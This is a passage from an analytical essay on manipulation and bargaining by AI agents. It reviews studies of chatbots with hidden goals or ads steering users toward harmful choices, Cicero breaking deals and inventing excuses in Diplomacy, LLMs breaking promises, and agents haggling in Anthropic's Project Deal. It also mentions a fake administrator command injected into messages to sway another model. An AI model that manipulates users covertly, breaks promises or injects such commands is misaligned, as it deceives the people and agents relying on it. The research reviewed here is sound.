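Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. A chatbot that recommends a van without mentioning that the dealer pays for the recommendation is highly covert. Researchers cannot measure covertness simply by asking people what they noticed, because people often misunderstand how a system works and the question itself can prompt them to say they felt influenced.

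Harm is the hardest axis to apply because it needs a comparison. One definition counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off on balance without it. If an agent talks the florist into a £7,000 van when a better one next door costs £6,500, she is worse off than if she had bought the one next door, but perhaps better off than if she had bought nothing. Some influence that people might call manipulative is beneficial. Making organ donation opt-out greatly increases registrations, partly because many people never get round to changing the default.

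Akbulut and colleagues address this by distinguishing two harms. The process harm is the attempt to get around someone's reasoning, which they count as a wrong even if it fails. The outcome harm is a changed belief or decision that damages the person's interests. An agent can cause the first without the second, for instance when the florist sees through the guilt trip and leaves.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* also considers who gains, focusing on influence that bypasses a user's deliberation and favours the assistant, its developer or a third party. The assistant might prolong a conversation because its training rewarded long ones, promote its developer's subscription, or send the user to an advertiser. The same features that make an assistant useful, such as fluent language and detailed knowledge of one person, make this kind of influence easier. A good friend's recommendation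 is persuasive for similar reasons, but the friend usually doesn't profit from it.

### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Many philosophers define manipulation as a kind of hidden influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it as influence that is intentional and covert and that exploits weaknesses in how the target makes decisions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user.

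The argument that manipulation must be covert is that people can defend themselves against influence they can see. Carroll and colleagues, who think covertness is probably necessary, classify influence that a person knows about as persuasion if the person willingly goes along with it, and as coercion if the person does not agree to it.

The guilt trip does not fit this division. The florist may know exactly why the agent keeps bringing up the bereaved family, resent it, and buy the van anyway. She has not agreed to the influence, but it is odd to call it coercion, since the agent has threatened nothing and removed none of her options. The philosopher Michael Klenk argued in a 2022 paper subtitled "Sometimes hidden, always careless" that manipulation can be overt. On his account, influence is manipulative when the influencer wants an effect and does not care whether the method helps the other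 person see their own reasons.

Defenders of the hidden-influence view can reply that the florist still doesn't know how strongly the guilt is affecting her. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, discuss a broad definition of subliminal influence, under which a person may be unaware of the attempt, of how it works or of its effect on the decision. The guilt trip could be covert in that last sense, but so could almost any influence. Few people know how much a well-drawn fuel chart has swayed them, and a definition that counts the chart as manipulation fails at its purpose of distinguishing manipulation from other influence.

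Franklin and colleagues themselves make a weaker claim. They accept that more covertness will on average mean more manipulation, but treat covertness as a proxy that fails in cases such as guilt trips. This seems the most defensible position. It implies that an agent that announces its stake has removed a common ingredient of manipulation but may still manipulate.

Klenk's account suits machines in one respect, because it requires neither malice nor secrecy. An agent rewarded in training only for sales is almost bound to be careless in his sense. But the same agent would be just as careless if it sent the florist an accurate service record only because records sell vans, and most people would call that honest selling. One solution is to judge each method by whether it gives her reasons she can check, and to treat the agent's carelessness as a warning that it may later choose a method that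 doesn't.

### An open bargainer and a hidden adviser

The axes are easiest to compare using two agents with the same stake. One is on the dealer's website and tells the florist that it works for the dealer. The other presents itself as an independent guide to vans, but the dealer pays it a commission on each sale.

| Axis | Dealer's open agent | "Independent" adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Gains from a sale and from a high price | Gains from a sale |
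| Intent | Plans its messages to get a good deal | Plans its advice to bring about the sale |
| Covertness | Its aim is open, but its lowest price is secret | Its aim and its payment are secret |
| Harm | She may pay more than she had to | She may buy the wrong van and stop looking |

The two agents differ mainly in covertness, and barely in incentive or intent. If incentive and intent were enough for manipulation, every shopkeeper would be a manipulator. The florist can haggle with the open agent, doubt its praise and ask a mechanic, but she sees no reason to do any of this with the adviser. An open agent can still manipulate her with guilt or false urgency, but having a stake is not in itself manipulation.

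A hidden stake does not always leave the recipient worse off, however, because trusting a slightly biased adviser can be better than getting only vague advice from one known to be biased. In the earlier cheap-talk example, the dealer wanted the florist to make 10 more deliveries a week than was right for the van. A florist who knew this could rely on the dealer only for "light work" or "heavy work", and her average loss, measured as the square of her error, would be about 308. A florist who thought the dealer was a neutral expert would believe its exact figure and be off by 10 deliveries, for a loss of about 100. This does not hold when the adviser wants the same outcome whatever the facts are. An adviser whose commission depends on selling this van has a reason to recommend it to everybody, so a trusting florist would act on a recommendation that carries no information about whether the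 van suits her.

### True but selective appeals to self-interest

Suppose the agent truthfully writes, "You will save £900 a year on diesel", but leaves out that insurance will cost her £1,100 more. The message appeals to her own interest, but she would lose £200 a year overall. Carroll and colleagues give a similar case, in which someone who does not want you to board a plane tells you about real plane crashes.

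Leaving out information cannot by itself make a message manipulative, because every argument leaves something out. Recipients also expect some omissions. The florist does not expect a dealer to recommend the garage next door, and Cicero's opponents did not expect a rival to announce its attacks. These omissions therefore create no false belief.

The insurance case is different because "You will save £900" suggests that she will be £900 better off, which the agent knows is false. If the agent left out the insurance because mentioning it would lose the sale, it intended her to believe something false, and it deceived her with true statements. This is manipulation on the hidden-influence view, because the omission is hidden, and on Klenk's, because the agent is indifferent to her reasons. If she knows that she is talking to the seller, she has more chance to ask about running costs, and the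 omission does less damage. The same sentence is worse from the "independent" adviser, because she is relying on the adviser to have included all the costs.

An agent can mislead in the same way with a mutual-benefit proposal, by truthfully saying that the deal is better than no deal while concealing a much better one elsewhere. The useful test is whether the person would still accept the agent's reason after learning what it chose to omit. If the agent expects that she would not, it is no longer giving her reasons she can evaluate.

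### What a hidden aim did to people's choices

The best-known experiment on such advisers, reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is small. It randomly assigned 233 people to one of three agents, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and to either financial or emotional decisions. In the financial part, each participant read a ready-made request from an imaginary shopper looking for a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine or an online clothes shop. The emotional part dealt with low self-esteem, a quarrel with a close friend and criticism at work.

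Each problem had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be best. In the shopping problems, the others were a product that probably did not exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low initial price but an expensive subscription. Participants rated all four options, talked to the agent for at least ten turns and rated them again.

The neutral agent was told to give unbiased help. The manipulative agent had a secret target among the bad options. It scored 100 points if the person came to prefer that target, 50 for another bad option and none for the best one. The third agent had the same target and a list of 11 psychological tactics.

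| What people did after the chat | Neutral agent | Secret target | Secret target and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

These figures come from the detailed results; the abstract gives slightly different ones for the financial decisions. A switch from one harmful option to another counts as harmful, so the 61 per cent in the top row may include people whose first choice was already harmful. The ratings changed in the same direction. For financial decisions, the secret target's average score rose from 5.5 to 7.0 out of 10 with the manipulative agent and from 5.5 to 5.7 with the neutral one.

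Most people did not seem to notice the manipulation. In the financial part, 87 per cent found the manipulative agent helpful, and only 5 people out of 38 mentioned an ulterior motive without being asked. The agent with the list of tactics was no better at changing people's choices, but 11 people out of 38 remarked on its motives.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but the size of the difference is uncertain. With about 40 people in each group, the 33-point gap for financial decisions could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 45 points if every choice were independent. Each person made three choices, so they were not independent, and the true range is wider. A statistical model that allowed for differences between people still found a clear effect.

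A bigger problem is that the choices were hypothetical. Participants advised an imaginary shopper about unbranded products, with none of their own money at risk and no way to look up reviews, so the study may exaggerate how easily an agent could sway a careful buyer. It also cannot show whether anyone would have paid, or would have felt the same a week later.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough and that sophisticated tactics add little. But even their simpler agent had each participant's personality scores and was told to consider the related weaknesses before replying. The experiment shows that an agent set up to mislead people can do so. It gives much less evidence that an agent with an ordinary commercial stake would mislead people on its own.

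### Advertisements inside the answers

Advertising is a more realistic stake. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), published in a computing journal in 2025 as *Ads that Talk Back*, describes a chatbot the researchers built to recommend products in its answers. It identified the topic of the conversation, inferred the user's interests and personality from their messages, and worked in one of ten products for that topic, chosen at random. Someone who asked for a diet and exercise plan might get one that recommended a particular calorie-counting app, as two of the researchers later explained in an article republished by Inside Retail.

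The 179 participants thought they were assessing a chatbot's personality. They completed a few everyday tasks, such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter, and then used the chatbot freely. For some it showed no advertisements, for some it showed unlabelled advertisements, and for some it showed the same advertisements with a small "Sponsored" link under the reply. Each version ran on either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5, so there were six groups of about 30 people.

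Between 67 and 88 per cent of participants in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One said the chatbot seemed to be "just giving suggestions". Users of GPT-4o with unlabelled advertisements rated its answers more helpful and credible than any other group did. About half of the participants shown a "Sponsored" link did not notice it. After learning about the practice, participants described it as manipulative and intrusive.

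This is strong evidence of covertness but weak evidence of harm. The researchers asked people whether the chatbot had influenced them but did not measure what they bought. Only seven participants clicked a link in the replies. The researchers picked the products at random from a plausible list, so some of the recommendations may have been good. Each group had 30 people, so GPT-4o's higher ratings could partly reflect who happened to be assigned to it. The chatbot also advertised whenever a product was even remotely relevant, about eight times per conversation, so its advertisements may have been easier to spot than those of a commercial service.

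An AI agent could now have a hidden commercial stake in what it recommends. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026 and within six weeks was reportedly earning from them at a rate of about $100 million a year. OpenAI said that advertisements would not alter ChatGPT's replies. If it keeps to that, they are closer to ordinary advertising than to paid advice, but a user cannot check this by reading a reply.

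Gentle instructions are enough to make many models favour a sponsor's products. According to *Just Ask for a Table*, Wu and colleagues gave 23 leading models such instructions, and most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. No travellers took part, so the study does not show whether people would buy the more expensive flight. *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, a 2026 conference paper, describes the underlying conflict of interest. Developers train models to satisfy users but also use them to earn money from advertisers, and the best answer for the user may not be the one that earns money.

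### How often a stake alone leads to manipulation

Google DeepMind's experiments come closest to separating a stake from an instruction to manipulate. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies on public policy, investment and dietary supplements, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using the company's Gemini 3 Pro model. Some participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal and orders to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to the same model when it had the hidden goal but no such orders, and was told not to invent facts or deceive anyone.

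In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of replies from the model told to manipulate contained at least one of the eight manipulative cues, compared with 8.8 per cent from the model given only the goal. If the second model's manipulative replies were spread at random, 37 per cent of its five-reply conversations would contain at least one. They probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the share smaller.

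This is the best evidence for the view that a stake is enough to make an agent manipulate, but it has two gaps. The control group read cards, so nobody knows how many of these cues the model would produce with no goal. Some of the cues can also be fair argument. An appeal to fear counts as a cue, but a warning about flooding may be frightening because floods are dangerous.

The model instructed to manipulate usually changed minds no more than the one without that instruction. In the policy studies, both versions shifted beliefs and willingness to sign a petition more than the cards did, and did not differ significantly from each other. In the investment studies, both persuaded more people to stake a small bonus, up to £1 in Britain, on the strategy they had chosen. Participants believed this money was real, so the result is stronger evidence than a choice made for an imaginary shopper. The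 instruction to manipulate mainly helped the model strengthen beliefs people already leaned towards about investments and reverse their preferences about supplements.

The model also did worst on supplements. When it wasn't told to manipulate, it strengthened people's preferences less than the cards did, and neither version led more people to give up part of their bonus for a trial. Participants found the model repetitive. The researchers suspect that its safety training on health made it stick closely to the information it had, and the health cards, which presented reviews from supposed focus groups, may have been more convincing. Results also differed between India and the other two countries on nearly every measure, so a single figure for how manipulable people are would mean little.

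Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change people's beliefs and actions, while those that disparaged other people or cast doubt on the recipient's surroundings were more likely to change beliefs. These are only correlations, so the tactics may not have caused the outcomes. For example, an agent may appeal to guilt because the recipient is already refusing.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found a similar gap between tactics and effects in ordinary requests for advice. Their 1,035 participants asked GPT-4o about matters such as loneliness, investing or whether to trust companies with their data. In some conversations the model had a hidden harmful aim, such as making the user depend on it, and in others a hidden benevolent one. The team applied existing methods for detecting manipulation to every transcript and compared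 the scores with how much participants' beliefs had changed. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the change, and the correlation was weak (0.14).

Beliefs moved by about 16 points out of 100 on average, but this figure counts movement in either direction, and the median change was close to zero. If half the participants had moved up by 16 points and half down by 16, the average would be the same, with no net persuasive effect. Some people also give a different rating when they answer the same question twice. The figure shows that people's answers were unstable after these conversations, but not that the hidden aims steered them.

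An agent's hidden aims can also be fairly obvious. When Smith and colleagues tested an early manipulative agent on 12 volunteers, it was often so heavy-handed that people recognised the manipulation without help. The team made the agent subtler before the main experiment.

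## Did Cicero keep its word, and did its words persuade?

The view that a language agent can bargain honestly relies heavily on Cicero. Cicero supports that view only if it kept its word and its messages changed what other players did. Meta's team checked that the messages matched the plans behind them and added up the final scores, but this does not settle either question. Other researchers have since analyzed the original games and run new ones.

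### The charge of deception

Meta AI presented Cicero's "use of honesty" as a strength. After reading the game transcripts, Park, Goldstein and colleagues concluded in *AI Deception* (2023) that Cicero had broken deals and planned at least one betrayal in advance. They define deception as systematically creating false beliefs in others in pursuit of some goal other than the truth. Under this definition, a program can deceive without having beliefs or wishes of its own if its behaviour regularly misleads people and serves a goal such as winning.

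Their main example is a game in which Cicero played France. It first agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they could go ahead. It finished the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

In another game, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to turn on it. On another occasion, Cicero's servers went down for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

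The girlfriend message was plainly false, but it had nothing to do with Cicero's planned moves. The planner did not control small talk, so the language model wrote what a human player might have written, and the filters missed it. Park and colleagues suggest that the message may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. That is possible, but their definition requires a regular pattern, and this was a single excuse. The broken agreements are more serious because players bargain over their allies' promises.

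Park told Courthouse News that Cicero had become "a master of deception". A handful of examples cannot show that, because some of the thousands of messages Cicero sent were bound to be false. Meta's own tests of the language model and its filter imply that roughly 3 in every 100 messages, or about four a game, contradicted Cicero's plan. The estimate is crude, since both tests were small, but it means that Cicero would have made some false statements about its plans even if it had never changed them.

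### A plan that changes without notice

The designers' claim and the charge can both be true. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Mike Lewis, a member of the team, who wrote that Cicero's messages all correspond to actions it currently plans to take. He added, "However, sometimes it changes its mind". The plan could change after any message, and nothing in Cicero's design made it tell the people who had heard the old one.

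Cicero can mislead a player even if every message is honest when Cicero sends it. Suppose that, playing France, it truthfully tells England that it will stay out of the North Sea. Two minutes later Germany offers to support an attack there, so Cicero recalculates its plan and truthfully tells Germany that it will attack. England still believes the first message. A warning to England would probably lower Cicero's expected score, so the value filter is likely to drop any draft that contains one.

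Park and colleagues reply that this cannot explain the North Sea case, because Cicero made its promise to England after agreeing on the invasion with Germany. *We Need to Talk About Cicero*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that Cicero could technically have changed its mind, switching its plan from attacking to defending and back between messages. But the essay calls this an absurd way to think about deception, because an intention that flips every few seconds is hardly an intention.

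The essay compares two people who agree to share a flat with a friend and then back out. One had already signed for another flat and kept quiet to avoid an awkward conversation. The other meant to move in but then got a dream job in another town. Only the first lied at the start, but the second would also do wrong by saying nothing for weeks. People who change a plan are expected to tell whoever is relying on it, and Cicero had no procedure for doing this.

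Cicero's assurance in the North Sea game was worthless to England, whichever explanation is right. The transcripts don't show which one is, because they contain the messages and orders but not the plan Cicero held when it wrote each message.

Cicero was also honest only in a narrow sense. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that the planner supplied only the orders for the current turn, while a model that imitated human players supplied the intended actions for later turns. A message about next year therefore described what a typical player might do, not a plan Cicero had made. An intent is also just a list of orders, with no obvious way to represent a conditional promise such as "I will defend you if you are attacked".

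Intents also did not contain reasons. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* describes a game in which Cicero, as Turkey, told another player that it was moving a fleet into the Black Sea to support that player's move into Romania. It told the truth about the fleet, but the reason it gave was apparently false, because it was already supporting the same move from Bulgaria. This matters especially for persuasion because the planner chose Cicero's proposals, but the language model made up the reasons for them by imitating people.

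One remedy is to make some agreements binding. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, an earlier study of Diplomacy, agents negotiated joint plans as contracts. Cicero's opponents had no binding agreements to protect them.

### Counting broken promises

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues compared Cicero's conduct with that of people. They ran 24 games, each with two to four human players from Diplomacy forums, who received at least $70 for about three hours. Copies of Cicero took the remaining seats. The players knew they would face a computer but had to guess which countries it was playing.

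Before each turn's ten minutes of negotiation, the human players entered their planned moves. The researchers recorded the plan Cicero had calculated. They could then compare each player's initial plan, messages and final orders.

A player breaks a commitment by saying that they will take an action, or agreeing to someone else's proposal, and then leaving that action out of their final orders. A player persuades by suggesting an action that was not in the recipient's initial plan but appears in the recipient's final orders. If *a* is the action in the message, *I* the initial plan and *F* the final orders, then:

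broken commitment: *a* ∉ *F* (sender's orders)

persuasion: *a* ∈ *F* and *a* ∉ *I* (recipient's orders and plan)

Suppose Germany plans to move to the North Sea and England suggests Sweden instead. If Germany orders the move to Sweden, England has persuaded it. If Germany agrees to Sweden but attacks Norway, Germany has broken a commitment. This definition doesn't depend on motive, so an unannounced change of mind counts as a broken commitment just as a lie does. These unannounced changes are the cases that Lewis's defence sets aside.

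The researchers used 8,878 pieces of human-labelled text to train a program to translate messages into moves, and applied both definitions to the new games.

| Sender and recipient | Messages that broke a commitment | Suggestions adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% (35 of 2,276) | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% (63 of 5,151) | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.76% (53 of 6,960) | 10.9% |
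| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% (77 of 13,319) | 7.0% |

Per message, Cicero broke its word to people about half as often as they broke theirs to each other. But each copy of Cicero sent almost twice as many messages per game as each person did, about 205 against 107. As a result, they broke a similar number of commitments per game, about 1.3 for each copy of Cicero and 1.4 for each person.

The counts are unreliable. In a sample of about 4,800 messages, the program flagged 39 as broken commitments, but experts agreed with only 20 of those. It also missed 8 of the 28 that the experts identified. The comparison between Cicero and people is valid only if the program makes similar mistakes about both, and it may not. It sometimes interpreted a short reply such as "Sure" as a commitment to a specific move, and it could not detect a false promise of friendship. In one game, a human playing Italy warmly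 accepted an alliance with Cicero, which was playing Turkey, and deceived it, but the program did not flag this. People often lie about relationships, so the program probably undercounts their deception more than Cicero's.

Human players thought that 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of messages from other people. These suspicions were unreliable. In one sample, experts agreed with players about only 5 of the 289 messages that the players suspected. The experts were unreliable too. They recognised only 3 of the 75 messages that senders had themselves marked as lies, because outsiders have no way to detect many lies.

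People also lied to Cicero more often than to each other. They marked as lies 273 of the messages they sent it, about 5 per cent, and 45 of those they sent each other, or 2 per cent. (The researchers divide both numbers by all the messages people sent, which gives 3.7 and 0.6 per cent.) By the end of a game the players were good at identifying the bots, and they may have felt that a program would not hold a grudge.

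The other players doubted Cicero more although it broke its word less often per message, which weakens the argument that honesty helps a player by earning trust. Honesty can earn trust only if the others can tell who is honest. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) reports attempts to detect deceptive offers before players submit their orders, for example by having a language model predict the sender's moves and compare them with the message.

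### Why people followed Cicero's advice less

People adopted 21.1 per cent of the moves that other people suggested to them and 10.9 per cent of those that Cicero suggested. Both people and Cicero made suggestions in about 8 per cent of their messages, or roughly 180 attempts between people and 560 from Cicero to people. The gap in adoption rates is too wide to be chance, although all the attempts come from the same 24 games. The program was also more accurate here, with a precision of 0.81.

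Cicero may have been less persuasive because it wrote less convincing messages, or because people discounted anything they thought came from a bot. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, since everyone knew that bots were playing. The experiment's definition of persuasion may also put Cicero at a disadvantage, because it excludes suggestions that recipients already meant to follow, and Cicero's planner favoured suggestions that recipients were fairly likely to follow anyway. On the other hand, the definition counts recipients as persuaded even if they switched to the suggested move for an unrelated reason.

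Cicero was itself hard to persuade, adopting 8.6 per cent of people's suggestions. Jonathan May, a co-author of the study, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that it "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous" and hardly reacts to what others tell it. He attributes its strength to having seen a lot of Diplomacy and knowing which moves to make.

### Winning by moves

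Copies of Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. They held 99 of the 168 seats, so with equal chances for every seat they would have won about 14. The advantage is clearer by country. As Austria, people finished with an average of 1.0 supply centres and Cicero with 7.9. As Turkey, the averages were 1.1 and 6.9. People did about as well as Cicero only as Italy, averaging 3.9 against 4.1.

To find out how much talking contributed, the researchers ran another 180 games in which Cicero played all seven countries. In each game three randomly chosen copies could send messages and four could not. In a third of the games the three wrote normally. In another third only the parts of their messages about moves got through, and in the rest they sent random messages taken from old games.

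The best form of communication, messages about moves alone, added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages. The 95 per cent confidence interval was −0.5 to 0.9, so the effect may have been zero. Playing France, the strongest country, instead of Russia, a middling one, added 2.8 supply centres, about 14 times as many.

That result applies to copies of Cicero talking to each other, and Cicero pays little attention to messages. People pay more attention, so the same messages might help Cicero more against them. A direct test would have people play against a Cicero with restricted language to see whether it still wins. Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed five to ten such games as future work. Until someone runs that test, the evidence that it won by strategy is strong but indirect. Cicero was excellent at choosing moves, ordinary at keeping promises and poor at changing people's minds.

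Cicero therefore gives only limited support to the honest-bargaining view. A mostly truthful agent won, but the games don't show that its truthful proposals persuaded people. Cicero could also win through its moves on the board, whereas a van dealer's agent has to rely on its words and its price to win over the florist. Cicero gives no more support to the fear that such agents are skilled manipulators, since the people it played against were more persuasive.

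### Newer models in the same game

General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without special training. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that describes the board in text and lets any model negotiate and submit orders. They had each model play France against six copies of a small model. All the models dated from mid-2025 or earlier and were far weaker than current ones.

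For four of the models, the researchers used GPT-4o to identify France's promises in eight games and check them against its next orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 per cent of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51 per cent, with the other two in between. These figures are not comparable with Cicero's 0.76 per cent, which is a share of all its messages, and most of those contained no promise.

| Type of promise | Share broken, lowest to highest of the four models |
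|---|---|
| To stay out of the way | 10% to 30% |
| Not to attack | 19% to 49% |
| To join an attack | 60% to 78% |
| To support another unit | 66% to 76% |

Duffy and colleagues take this as a sign that the models understood which promises would limit their strategy most and broke those. Some of the broken promises may instead have been mistakes. The game rejected 6 to 14 per cent of the models' orders as invalid, and the models had particular trouble with support orders. A model that promised support and then wrote an impossible order would seem to have broken its promise on purpose. The judge was also fallible, agreeing with other runs of the same model on 84 per cent of a small sample.

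A second experiment tested persuasion in a position where every other country regarded Turkey as an enemy. The researchers told the model playing Turkey to improve relations using one particular method. Appeals to reason, fairness and empathy had almost no effect. Apologies and lies did better, with lies succeeding 11 per cent of the time. A fake administrator's command, inserted into the message with an instruction to obey, succeeded 31 per cent of the time.

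The recipient was always the same small model, Mistral Small, and success meant only that it stopped labelling Turkey an enemy, whatever it then did on the board. The result is therefore weaker evidence against honest argument than it appears. Fake commands also exploit a weakness specific to language models. The experiment is a warning about agents that negotiate with other agents, but it provides very little evidence of how people would respond.

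Duffy and colleagues also compared games with and without conversation. OpenAI's o3 outscored Kimi K2 by 3.1 points without conversation, but by only 0.65 points, well within chance, with it. The researchers suspect that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it less likely to take their territory. Like Cicero, o3 was the better strategist but gained no extra advantage from talking.

Among people, talk and success do go together. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, had a language model label messages from about 4,000 human games for eight tactics, such as reasoning, compliments and apologies. Players who used any of them tended to gain more supply centres that year. Discussing specific moves had the strongest correlation with gains, at 0.24, followed by building rapport at 0.20. Even the stronger correlation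 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in gains, and successful players may talk more because others seek them out. But eventual winners used more of these tactics than losers who held the same number of centres, so that is less likely to be the full explanation.

Li and colleagues then asked three fairly small models to reply to messages from 1,000 points in these games. The models offered less reassurance than people did and expressed fewer personal thoughts. Further training on 18,420 messages from turns in which human players had gained ground made the models' style more like people's, but both gaps largely remained. The researchers did not test the retrained models in full games, so they could not tell whether the new style would win any supply centres.

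## Who gains when agents bargain

A buyer and a seller can't see who did better out of a deal, as Diplomacy players can by counting supply centres. Each side's gain depends on the highest price the buyer would pay or the lowest price the seller would accept, and each keeps that limit private.

Suppose someone would sell an old bicycle for $30 or more, and someone else would pay up to $75 for it. The surplus is $45, and the price determines how the buyer and seller split it.

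| Price | Seller gains | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|
| $38 | $8 | $37 |
| $65 | $35 | $10 |

As with the florist's van, an agent could truthfully call either price good for both sides, so the claim gives no information about how they share the $45.

An equal split, at $52.50, is the obvious candidate for a fair price, and people sometimes reach it. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found in experiments that human negotiators consistently settled at $230,000, the midpoint of their bargaining range. But aiming for the middle requires some idea of both limits, so hagglers often split the difference between their offers instead, which can favor one side. If the seller asks for $75 and the buyer offers $55, they meet at $65, and the seller gets $35 of the $45.

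### An office market run by agents

In Anthropic's experiment *Project Deal* (published April 2026), two AI agents agreed on $65 for a broken folding bike. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recruited 69 of its own employees in San Francisco and gave each of them $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for a few minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Their agents then posted items and haggled on the office messaging system without going back to anyone for approval.

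Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real, and participants did not know which until they had completed a survey. Agents in that market struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

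Anthropic compared the models using 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each. The price gaps may overstate Opus's haggling skill, because the agents chose their own trading partners and Opus may have found better ones.

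The folding bike went for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same seller and buyer each time. If the seller's minimum had been $30 and the buyer's maximum $75, as in the invented example, switching from Opus to Haiku would have moved $27, or 60 per cent of the surplus, from the seller to the buyer.

People's instructions mattered much less than which model bargained for them. Some had asked for a hard bargainer, and others had asked for a friendly one because they would be dealing with colleagues. Items from the aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also set higher asking prices. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the remaining difference could have been due to chance.

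### Why the losers did not notice

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning balanced. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents, the weaker model, averaged 4.06. People represented by Haiku seemed not to realise that they had done worse, even though their agent, unlike an adviser with a hidden stake, was working for them.

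The most likely explanation is that the deals were good for both sides. A seller who would take $30 and gets $38 has gained, and she can't tell from the sale that the buyer might have paid $65. Delegating the haggling to an agent makes this harder to notice, because she isn't there to sense that the buyer would pay more. Anthropic showed participants their results from all four markets before the survey, but each market had left them with a different set of purchases and sales, so a difference of a couple of dollars per item was easy to miss.

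The survey was also a crude measure. An average of 4 can come from deals that were all fair, or from lopsided deals that favoured each side equally often. Only 28 people had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, and 17 of them preferred their Opus results while 11 preferred their Haiku results. Chance could easily produce that gap, but the gap would also fit about three in five people really being able to tell the difference. The safest conclusion is that the disadvantage was not obvious to the people who had it.

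Anthropic calls the project a pilot with a self-selected group, and it provides little evidence about bargaining between strangers with money at risk. The participants worked for the company that made the models and were trading small items with colleagues, and nobody had designed an agent to exploit anyone. Even so, some agents made things up. One that was arranging a day out with a colleague's dog apologised for its slow reply by saying it had been busy moving house. Cicero once gave a similar excuse, saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

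### When the stronger model does not win

Other experiments have agents negotiate prices with each other in imaginary sales. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), models with more parameters got bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers, and the choice of seller model affected the outcome more than the choice of buyer model. Weak agents sometimes agreed to deals that were not in their owner's interest. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that committed a buyer to paying $900 for an iPhone when the buyer had hoped to spend $500.

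In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between models over supply contracts, in which the buyer knew how much demand to expect and the seller did not. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of their negotiations, mid-range models did so in 0.6 per cent, and the strongest never did.

How the two sides shared the gains depended more on which company had made the model than on how strong it was. When models bargained against copies of themselves, the buyer took 40 per cent of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models. Strength was an unreliable guide between companies, and the strongest Qwen model kept only 27 per cent as a seller against other companies' models. In *Project Deal* the stronger model came out ahead, but both models were Claudes.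 Liang and Xu found the same pattern among OpenAI's models, where replacing the buyer with a weaker model cut the buyer's share from 37.9 to 35.2 per cent.

The split depended most on how patient each agent was instructed to be. An agent that loses little by waiting can hold out for a better offer. Differences in stated patience accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the split that the experiment's design produced. A company can freely choose how patient its agent is told to be, regardless of how much delay would actually hurt the company.

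This seems at odds with the weak effect of instructions in *Project Deal*, though "be aggressive" is vaguer than a stated cost of delay. Instructions also mattered in *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025), an experiment in which people wrote the instructions for buyer and seller agents. Prices varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves, and the results depended systematically on who had written an agent's instructions.

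An agent's friendliness does not show that its offer is generous. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) reviews research on the personalities of negotiating agents, including a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between agents instructed by people. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, and dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. These are correlations across many designs, but they suggest that an agent may be friendly because friendliness gets better terms.

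### Training a buyer on its own gain

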